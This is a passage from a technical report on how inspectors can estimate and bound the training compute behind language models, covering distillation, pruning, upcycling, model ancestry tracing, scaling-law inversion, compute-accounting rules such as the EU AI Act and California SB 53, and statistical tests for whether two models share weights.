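A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one for distillation:

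L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L*))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L* is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate. A better teacher lowers the first term but can increase the amount added to it, so beyond a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

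Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training tokens affected the student's loss only through the teacher's loss, so their formula leaves them out. A small teacher trained for longer and a larger one trained for less time can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute, and the formula predicts the same performance from their students. An inspector therefore couldn't work out the teacher's compute from how well the student predicts text, though the student may carry other signs of its teacher.

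The experiments used students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. But in a few runs the student did better than its teacher, which the formula can't reproduce because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. The students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the law may not hold for a student that sees only text the teacher wrote. The 70-billion-parameter teacher in the example is well outside the tested range.

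Within that range, distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the student's compute or token budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had another use, such as serving customers or teaching more students. Once the budget reached that threshold, ordinary training caught up even if the teacher already existed. If the developer needed only one student and had to train the teacher too, ordinary training with the same total compute always produced a better student.

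Distillation moves much of the compute into the teacher's training run. It doesn't reduce the total compute needed to produce a single model from scratch. Training a teacher for only one student is wasteful, but a developer trying to keep the final run under a compute limit might accept the waste.

The ratio of 135 is also much higher than efficiency alone would suggest. Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a compute budget that covers both the teacher and the student. For a student of at least 10 billion parameters and a budget of at least 10^25 FLOP, the split is roughly equal between the student's run, the teacher's forward passes and the teacher's training, so cumulative compute would be about three times that of the final run. Much higher ratios are likely when a company trained the teacher as a separate product, or when somebody wants the final run to look small.

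### Cutting a model down

Pruning with distillation starts the student from part of the teacher's weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues used it on Nemotron-4 15B, a 15.6-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on 8 trillion tokens, in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). They ran 1,024 text samples through the model to see which units, attention heads and other parts produced the strongest signals, and removed the weaker ones. They then trained the smaller network to match the original's output probabilities. The resulting models are called Minitron.

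Minitron 8B needed 94 billion tokens of this retraining. Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model of similar size, was trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many. Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 54.7% for Nemotron-3 8B and 66.6% for the 15-billion-parameter original.

By the 6ND rule, Minitron 8B's final run took about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The teacher's forward passes added about 2.9 × 10^21, and training the teacher had taken 7.5 × 10^23. Cumulative compute was therefore about 160 times that of the final run, and around four times the 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for Nemotron-3 8B. Anyone who compared only the final runs would conclude that Minitron 8B, the better model, had needed about one-fortieth of Nemotron-3 8B's compute.

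Muralidharan and colleagues are clear about this difference. They put the saving at 40 times for each additional model but only 1.8 times for the whole family of three. In units of 10^17 FLOP, one training step costs 4.4 for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 for the 8-billion and 1.2 for a 4-billion one. Training all three from scratch for the same number of steps costs 8.1 per step. If the two smaller models need a fortieth as many tokens, the average falls to

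4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 ≈ 4.5

and 8.1/4.5 is 1.8. The large model accounts for nearly all the remaining cost.

They also tested how much of the benefit came from the teacher, by training 4-billion-parameter models in different ways:

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 24.4% |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 26.2% |
| Pruned from the 15-billion-parameter model | Ordinary | 150 billion | 24.6% |
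| Pruned from the 15-billion-parameter model | Distillation | 100 billion | 37.8% |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 42.5% |

All the runs except the 400-billion-token one used the same compute, counting the teacher's forward passes during distillation. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The inherited weights did not improve the MMLU score until the teacher's outputs were added, although they did help on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A record of the ancestor model without the distillation would have omitted the step that mattered most for MMLU.

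Some compute also went into models that nobody kept. To choose a shape for Minitron 8B, Muralidharan and colleagues retrained 15 candidates on about 1.8 billion tokens each. Together, these runs used about 27 billion tokens, more than a quarter as many as the main retraining run.

Later Minitron models show how easily a reported token count can leave out a training stage. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and produced two models of about 4 billion parameters. According to *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, the process used about 94 billion tokens for distillation and another 100 billion for "teacher correction", which is further training of the teacher before distillation. The teacher is twice the student's size, so this correction took about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly twice as much as the student's own run. A developer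 who reported only the 94 billion tokens would describe the student's run accurately but omit the larger training stage.

### Building a model up

Upcycling also starts from inherited weights, but it enlarges a dense model by copying parts of it to form the experts. A new part, the router, starts with random weights and learns which experts should handle each token. The experts are identical at first, so it doesn't matter which ones the router selects, and the new model begins with the same loss as the old one.

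Early results on how much upcycling saves seemed to conflict. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Komatsuzaki and colleagues whose findings would imply a large saving. On those findings, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens and then upcycled with 0.4 trillion more would match a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion. A 2024 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that training from scratch caught up with upcycling much sooner.

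If the larger saving holds, upcycling can reduce total compute as well as move some of it out of the final run. In the design that Liew and colleagues studied most, the mixture of experts uses 1.75 times as many parameters per token as the dense model. At that ratio, the upcycled run would account for about a quarter of total compute, and the total would be about a third lower than for training from scratch.

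Liew and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by training dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and upcycling them after different numbers of tokens. For a fixed design, the loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model and D₂ is the number used after upcycling. The other letters are fitted constants. A larger D₁ gives the upcycled model a better start, but it also makes the exponent on D₂ less negative, so the model improves more slowly. Their suggested explanation is that the copied experts already work well, which makes it harder for them to become different from one another.

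Upcycling's advantage over training from scratch therefore fades. For a model with eight experts built from a 1-billion-parameter dense model, the estimated break-even point is about 4 billion tokens. If the dense model trained on 4 billion tokens and the upcycled model on another 4 billion, a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 4 billion would do equally well. The break-even point falls as models get larger. For a 7-billion-parameter dense model, the formula gives a little over 1 billion tokens, although that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

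They also found that a developer with no existing model should train the final design directly, because training a dense model first and then upcycling it gives a worse result for the same total compute. Like distillation, upcycling works best when the earlier model already exists. A limit on final-run compute would also keep D₂ small, and upcycling has its greatest advantage when D₂ is small.

### How many models stand behind a model

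The examples so far have one ancestor each, but current models often have hundreds. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a system called ModSleuth that uses an AI agent to read a model's papers, documentation and code, list the models and datasets it depends on, and then do the same for each of those. They applied it to four releases with unusually good public records: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. These are some of the totals:

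| Model | Upstream models and datasets | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 465 | 5 steps |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409 | 8 steps |
| Olmo 3 Base | 181 | 4 steps |
| SmolLM3-Base | 78 | 3 steps |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 steps |

The totals include links to both models and datasets, but most lead to datasets. Only 317 of the 1,023 verified links for Nemotron 3 lead to an upstream model, as do 103 of the 481 for Olmo 3. The same upstream model can have several links, since it might write practice problems at one stage and mark answers at another.

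Only 28 of the 1,654 verified links across the four releases, or 1.7%, involved one model's weights coming directly from another's. In 350 links, or 21%, an upstream model or dataset had helped to generate, filter, rewrite or otherwise process training data. An inspector who could perfectly detect copied weights would therefore find only a small part of the ancestry. Adhikesaven and colleagues believe that many of the other kinds of dependency leave little or no trace in the weights.

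They don't give an overall rate at which documents omit dependencies. The nearest figure comes from the full graph of 9,112 links, which includes many models the four releases don't depend on. The only evidence for 23.5% of those links was in training code or scripts, so someone who read only the papers and model descriptions would have missed them. Some dependencies appeared only after several steps. DR Tulu's main paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from another system, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In several cases the developers hadn't known about a dependency.

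The true numbers are probably higher, because ModSleuth can find only what somebody has published. Developers who publish less may have just as many dependencies but appear to have almost none. There is also no complete list to check ModSleuth's results against. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make one by hand but gave up after many hours on a single model, so they used other AI models to check each link against the cited evidence.

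Calculating a model's total compute also requires deciding how much of each ancestor's compute to count. SmolLM3 trained partly on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, a small model that sorts text. The classifier had learned from ratings written by Llama-3-70B, whose training took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI. It would be strange to count all of that toward SmolLM3 when Llama only helped choose web pages. But if Llama had written the pages, it would have been a teacher in the ordinary sense, and there are many cases in between. If every ancestor counted in full, a large share of modern models would have a frontier model's compute added to their totals, and a compute threshold would no longer separate them.

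### What the rules count

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). That phrase could include a teacher model's training or only the stages in which the model's own weights changed. According to the same paper, the European Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 supported counting both the preparation of training data and the teacher models used for distillation. These were consultation proposals, so what developers must count today may differ.

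California's SB 53 is narrower. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, its threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But counting fine-tuning doesn't by itself add the teacher's compute to the student's total, because a student that starts from random weights isn't a fine-tuned model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature also narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, so it wouldn't cover a strong student whose counted compute is below that threshold.

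SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. It would have covered very large models and, above a second threshold, models made by fine-tuning them. According to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, fine-tuning meant adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. Upcycling might have met this definition, but distillation into a new network would not have.

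Casper and colleagues also list the bill behind New York's RAISE Act among measures whose requirements depend on development cost or compute. A cost test could help with some kinds of distillation, because a company that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute produced them but does know what it paid. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.

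Their main proposal is to count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system, including data preparation, teacher models, repeated calculations and abandoned branches. They call leaving this spending out the "distillation loophole" and say that accounting advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would allow it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped teach it. They accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that later proves useful for a particular model.

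They would make two exceptions. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can show that it doesn't make the model more capable. They could also leave out the compute behind free, openly available models and data, because records of that compute are often poor and these resources give every developer a minimum level of ability for free. A regulator could still count anything the developer itself had released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute.

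Each developer would also have to submit an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a calculation for every activity and a justification for every estimate and exemption. These reports would document teacher models and other ancestor models, although a developer could still leave one out.

The exception for open models makes the count easier, but it weakens the connection between compute and ability. If the 70-billion-parameter teacher in the first example had been somebody else's open model, the developer would count its own run and the forward passes, which total 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained the same teacher privately, it would count 6.5 × 10^24, about 35 times as much. The student's weights could be identical in both cases, so an inspector would have to find out who trained the teacher and when they released it.

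## Whether a compute estimate is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

An inspector who can't tell whether a model was trained using a teacher model can still test how good it is and estimate how much compute it usually takes to train a model that good. Whether the actual compute is likely to be above or below that estimate depends on which computation the inspector wants to count and what they assume about the developer's methods.

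### Three quantities

A recipe is a developer's whole method: the network design, the data, the settings and any other models it uses. The recipe minimum is the least computation that any recipe known to the inspector needs to produce a model of a given size and ability. If the recipe needs a teacher model, the minimum includes the computation used to train the teacher. The recipe minimum falls whenever somebody publishes a method that needs less computation, whereas final-run compute and cumulative compute don't change once the model is finished, because they measure what the developer did.

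The recipe minimum is a lower bound on cumulative compute, provided the developer has no recipe more efficient than those the inspector knows.

A compute estimate based on a finished model's weights is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the compute used in the final training run. Suppose an inspector knew how Nvidia trained Nemotron-3 8B but didn't know about pruning, the technique used to make Minitron 8B. Minitron is the same size as Nemotron-3 8B and performs better, so the inspector would estimate that it took at least 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This estimate is about 38 times the compute of Minitron's final run, but less than a quarter of its cumulative compute.

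An upper bound needs the opposite assumption, that the developer's recipe was at least as efficient as some inefficient reference recipe. This is often reasonable for the final run of a competent company that pays for its own chips. But nothing in the weights rules out waste, and a developer could lower the estimate by making the model look weaker than it is. In either case, the true figure could be above the supposed upper bound.

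### Running a scaling law backwards

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models of up to 16 billion parameters at DeepMind and published the results in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained according to it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the penalty for a limited model, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, they give

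L = 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.179 ≈ 2.044

An inspector who has the file can count N and measure L, then solve for D:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

With a loss of 2.044, this returns 1 trillion tokens, and the 6ND rule then gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Small errors in the measured loss cause large errors in the token estimate. If the inspector's reading is 0.02 too high, the formula gives about 0.7 trillion tokens, and if it is 0.02 too low, about 1.5 trillion. An error of 0.02 is 1% of the loss but 11% of the data penalty, and the formula's exponent of 1/0.28 turns that 11% into an error of 30% to 50% in the tokens.

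The problem gets worse with longer training because the data penalty shrinks. If the developer had used 15 trillion tokens, the same reading errors would give estimates from 7 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. For a loss below about 1.865, the formula has no solution, because even unlimited data would not bring an 8-billion-parameter model that low. The formula works worst for small models trained for a very long time, which developers now often produce.

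The constants are also in dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the published constants were rounded too heavily and that the original fitting program had stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the early stop, which also explained why the published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

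Their refit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For the same model with 8 billion parameters, the choice of constants changes the answer considerably:

| Constants | Tokens if L = 2.044 | Tokens if L = 2.064 | Tokens if L = 2.024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.0 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Published, before rounding | 0.7 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
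| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 13 trillion |

The refit and the rounded version predict losses for this model at 1 trillion tokens that differ by only about 0.03. Either would do for a developer who wants to know roughly how good a planned model will be, but an inspector working backwards from the loss gets estimates that differ by a factor of 3.5.

Later work has mostly supported the Chinchilla law as a planning tool. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) decoded 115 points from the published chart and again found that model size and data should grow together, though its confidence interval was more than forty times as wide as the original. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the Chinchilla paper's model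 sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit under three interpretations of those sizes, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor mostly changed A and left α alone. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, which can happen if the count includes the table of word representations, changed α and the trend in the best ratio. It also raised E from 1.565 to 1.897 over the range they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues describe that rise as gentle, which is fair for planning, but it is nearly twice the whole data penalty of 0.179 in the inspector's calculation. The other constants shift to compensate for the models in the fit, but that compensation may not hold for the model under inspection, which may be much larger.

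Estimates can be much more uncertain for larger models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual method to fit the same formula to four published sets of training runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a chosen loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits.

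Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation wouldn't remove it entirely. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for these extremes, so a typical error would be smaller. However, a 300-fold gap in compute is realistic, since it is the gap between a calibration run of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and a suspect model at the EU's threshold.

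### Which way each error goes

Misreading the loss or choosing the wrong constants can make an estimate too high or too low. Most other errors have a known direction, but that direction may differ between final-run and cumulative compute. The table assumes that the inspector compares the model with others that developers trained from random weights in the ordinary way.

| What the inspector doesn't know | Estimate of final-run compute | Estimate of cumulative compute |
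|---|---|---|
| The model learned from a teacher | Too high | Usually too low |
| The model started from another model's weights | Too high | Usually too low |
| The developer had better algorithms or data | Too high | Too high, unless other models supplied the improvement |
| The developer trained the model on the test questions | Too high | Too high |
| The developer used an inefficient recipe | Too low | Too low |
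| The developer hid some of the model's ability | Too low | Too low |

The first two rows reflect the finding that distillation and upcycling usually take more total compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. The table leaves out abandoned runs because they count toward neither quantity. Under a rule that covers the whole project, though, abandoned runs make the true figure higher than the estimate.

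Some published compute figures omit part of the total. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models partly on paraphrased text, but its figures exclude the compute used to generate the paraphrases because that work can be done separately from training. This exclusion makes sense for comparing training methods, but an inspector who calibrated on those figures would underestimate a suspected developer's cumulative compute, even if the developer had followed the same recipe exactly.

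Differences in training data can mislead an inspector even when model size and the number of training tokens are the same. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens on three different datasets. By the 6ND rule, each run took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the models' average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. An inspector who inferred compute from scores, using the lowest-scoring dataset for calibration, would overestimate the compute used to train the highest-scoring model.

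The Chinchilla law describes how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Later training to answer questions or use tools can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text, so a compute estimate from the loss may be low even if the model had a large amount of reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores would reflect more of the added usefulness, but there is much less public data on how they grow with the compute used in this later training.

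### Progress since the calibration

Researchers usually express progress in algorithms and data as the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3 from the falling price of using open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 a year, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

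The highest of these central estimates is about 60, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The estimate is based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability, with the levels combined using subjective weights. This measure is close to what an inspector needs for a lower bound, because the recipe minimum depends on the most efficient developer rather than the average one.

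Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found published estimates running from about 1.1 to 300. His own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If an inspector's calibration is two years old, those rates change the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter example a great deal:

| Yearly factor | Reduction over two years | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP becomes |
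|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 9 times | 5.3 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 100 times | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| 50 | 2,500 times | 1.9 × 10^19 |

Uncertainty about the rate of progress affects the estimate far more than misreading the loss by 0.02. But the higher rates are hard to believe for a model whose size the inspector knows. At a factor of 10 a year, four years of progress would cut the example's 1 trillion tokens to 100 million, and nobody has shown that so little text could train 8 billion parameters to the same standard. Much of the measured progress comes from smaller models matching larger ones, and that part doesn't apply when the model's size is already known.

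Applying one yearly factor to every model also has more basic problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, f(C). The new algorithm needs only C/f(C) to match the old one's performance at compute C. If f(C) is 10 at C = 10^22 FLOP, the new algorithm needs 10^21 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small networks, and most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9, so an inspector can't simply multiply the gains reported for each technique. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design that reads tokens one at a time, grew from about 8 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. The researchers extrapolate from networks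 with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for modern models are very uncertain. But if they are right that some gains grow with scale, a correction measured on large models will be too big for small ones.

Some of this progress is also private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how small a model can be and still reach a given benchmark score. It attributes the efficiency gains about equally to methods that all firms share and methods particular to one firm. A recipe minimum based only on published methods could therefore be too high to be a safe lower bound for the companies an agreement most needs to cover.

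Some of the progress in final runs may come from moving compute elsewhere. Ho thinks most of the gains come from better data, and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of that argument. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If such savings explain the yearly factor, dividing by that factor might be right for final-run compute but would make an estimate of cumulative compute much too low. Ho isn't sure these savings explain all the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

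An inspector could avoid most of these corrections by training new comparison models each year with the best methods available. This would replace a compounded guess with a measurement, though it would be expensive for large models and wouldn't reveal private methods.

### A working lower bound on size

If the model is available only through a paid service, an inspector may not know how many parameters it has. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) shows how to estimate a lower bound on that number from the words the model returns. The method assumes that all large general-purpose models have seen famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible about equally often, and that how well a model remembers them depends mainly on its size.

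The exposure assumption has some support. Models largely agreed on which of the 37 famous texts were easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.906 between pairs of models. For four obscure texts, it was only 0.428. The absolute estimate then works as follows:

1. Take random fragments of 4 to 24 words from each famous text, 100 at each of six lengths, and ask the model for the next word. Ask in five different ways, and count the answer as correct if any of the five is.
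2. Calculate the model's accuracy for each text and length, then a second set of scores that subtracts its accuracy on the obscure texts. This gives 444 scores per model.
3. Combine the scores into a single number, z, using the weighting that best separates the models from one another.
4. Fit a curve that relates z to the known sizes of 19 dense open models, which have between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

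The fitted curve is

size = 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters

so a model with z = 0 would have about 41 billion parameters, and one with z = 2 about 142 billion. To test the method, Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn, refitted the curve and predicted the missing model's size. Every prediction was within a factor of two of the truth. The lower bound is therefore half the estimate.

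A second method compares two models directly. It averages their difference in accuracy for each text, then calculates the probability of a total difference that large if the sign of each text's difference were random. If that probability is below 5%, the model with the higher accuracy counts as larger. The test treats each text as one unit because a model that does well on *Hamlet* fragments of one length will also do well on those of other lengths. The final lower bound is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the biggest calibration model that the target beats, whichever is larger.

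Nikolić tested the procedure on 16 open mixture-of-experts models that had not been used in the calibration, and the bound was below the true size for all of them. It ranged from 11% of the true size for MiMo-V2-Pro to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B. Without the halving, the bound for WizardLM would have been too high, because the curve put the model at 302 billion parameters and it has only 176 billion.

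The error control is weaker than the 5% level might suggest. That level applies to one comparison between two models, and when the test found one calibration model larger than another, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The final bound uses the best of up to 19 such comparisons, so one false result can make it too high. The 19 calibration models also aren't fully independent. Both 405-billion-parameter models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B, so when Nikolić left one out, the other was still in the calibration.

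A developer could lower the estimate by training a model to forget famous texts. The estimate would still be a valid lower bound, but a looser one. Nikolić doesn't claim that the method works against deliberate evasion.

A bound on size also isn't a bound on compute. To get from one to the other, you need a minimum for the number of training tokens, which varies enormously between models of the same size. Nikolić's bound for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is 111 billion parameters. If the model were dense and OpenAI had trained it on at least 2 tokens per parameter, about the lowest ratio in Epoch AI's table, the total would be at least

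6 × (1.11 × 10^11) × (2.22 × 10^11) ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model is dense, and if it isn't, the calculation can greatly overstate its training compute. Nikolić's lower bound for DeepSeek V3.1 is 405 billion parameters, which is valid because the total is 670 billion. But DeepSeek V3.1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so putting 405 billion into the 6ND rule would overstate its training compute by a factor of 11. The result would therefore not be a lower bound on compute.

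Training length might also affect the size estimate. Nikolić lists it among the other factors that influence memorization and assumes that size matters more. If unusually long training let a small model memorize famous texts as well as a larger one does, the method would overestimate the small model's size.

### Logical depth

*Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), by the physicist Charles Bennett, formalizes the idea that a finished object can be evidence of a long calculation. Bennett asked how much work probably went into producing a string of digits. The amount of information in the string is a poor guide to this. A million coin tosses contain a lot of information, but producing them takes no calculation. A table of the moon's position on every day for a century contains no more information than the laws of motion and a starting position, but working it out from them takes a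 long calculation.

Bennett defined the depth of a string x, at significance level s, as

D_s(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s}

Here U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes U print x, and T(p) is the number of steps p takes. The length of p in bits is |p|, and p* is the shortest program that prints p. Depth is therefore the running time of the fastest program that prints x and cannot be shortened by s bits or more.

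Without the condition on length, every string would be shallow, because a program can contain the string and print it. For the lunar table, that program would be fast but very long. The condition rules it out because a few lines of physics can generate the table, and so can also generate the program that contains it. The coin tosses have no shorter description, so the condition allows a program that contains them, which makes them shallow.

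Bennett then proved what he called the slow-growth law, which states that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. Take an input x, a program chosen by tossing coins, and two significance levels, s₁ and a larger s₂. The law concerns the chance that the output's depth at level s₂ exceeds the input's depth at level s₁ plus the program's running time and a small constant. This chance is less than about

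2^(−(s₂ − s₁))

apart from a constant factor that depends on the computer. If the levels differ by 20 bits, that is roughly one in a million. Someone who finds a deep string and knows that all the inputs were shallow can therefore be confident that a long calculation took place.

The law doesn't guarantee this if one of the inputs was already deep. A program can copy the lunar table in moments, and the copy is as deep as the original. Bennett allowed for this by also defining depth relative to another string, and by that definition any string is shallow relative to itself. The long calculation still happened, but it may have happened before this program ran.

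Applying Bennett's law to neural networks is only an analogy, since he wasn't writing about them. In this analogy, random starting weights are a shallow input and a trained teacher is a deep one. A capable model is then evidence that somebody did a lot of computation at some time. This supports a lower bound on cumulative compute, but it doesn't show that the computation was in the final run.

The analogy can't supply a figure in FLOP, because no general procedure can calculate a string's depth and the definition covers every possible program, including training methods nobody has invented. Depth also describes the exact digits in a model's file, while an inspector cares more about the model's abilities. The training text may itself be deep, since it records centuries of human observation and thought, so even a developer who starts from random weights and uses no teacher model builds on that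 earlier work.

### What an inspector could write

A careful forensic report would state its assumptions next to each figure and give the lower bound separately from any estimate of what probably happened. Suppose the inspectors had trained their own comparison models and the cheapest one that matched the 8-billion-parameter model had taken 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose also that in tests on models with known histories, their estimates had never been more than twice the true cumulative compute. They could write:

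> The file contains 8 billion parameters. The least compute we needed to match its performance at this size was 3 × 10^22 FLOP, including the training of every other model we used. After halving that figure to allow for error, we estimate that the model's cumulative compute was at least 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP if the developer had no method more than twice as efficient as ours. If the developer also started from random weights and used no other model's outputs, the final run took at least that much. We have not established either condition. We cannot give an upper limit for final-run or cumulative compute, and we have not estimated the compute used in abandoned runs. These results are not evidence that the developer stayed below any compute limit.

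Under a treaty with a licensing threshold of 10^22 FLOP of cumulative compute, a lower bound between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP could count as evidence against a developer who had declared nothing. The same finding would not show whether the developer had complied with the EU's rules, because the true total could be above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

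## What weights reveal about ancestry and training data

A compute estimate can mislead an inspector who doesn't know whether the model started from another model's weights or learned from another model's outputs. Inspectors who have the suspected ancestor's weights can often tell whether the model started from them. It is much harder to tell whether the model learned from another model's outputs, or what text it learned from.

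### Testing whether two models are related

Suppose a developer says it trained a 7-billion-parameter model from random weights, but an inspector suspects it started from Llama 2. The inspector can measure how similar the two models' weights are, but also needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* addresses this with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which they are if each model started from its own random numbers.

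Because the units in a layer have no natural order, ordinary training was just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the first model as the original. The inspector therefore:

1. measures the similarity between the two files;
2. makes 99 copies of the first model, each with its units in a new random order;
3. measures the similarity between each copy and the second file;
4. ranks the original among the copies.

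If the models are unrelated, the original is no more likely than any of its 99 shuffled copies to be the most similar to the second file, so the probability that it ranks first is exactly 1 in 100. If one model descends from the other, unit 57 in one file still does roughly the same job as unit 57 in the other. Shuffling destroys that match, so the original is much more similar to the second file than the copies are. Statisticians call copies like these exchangeable, and this property makes the p-value exact whatever data either developer used. The test requires no retraining.

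With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the partners come in the same order. In a layer with only ten units, two unrelated models would match in exactly the same order about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Each layer gives its own p-value, and because you can shuffle the layers separately, these are independent. Fisher's method combines them:

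X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For unrelated models with L layers, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If two layers each have a p-value of 0.05, X is about 12 and the combined p-value is about 0.017.

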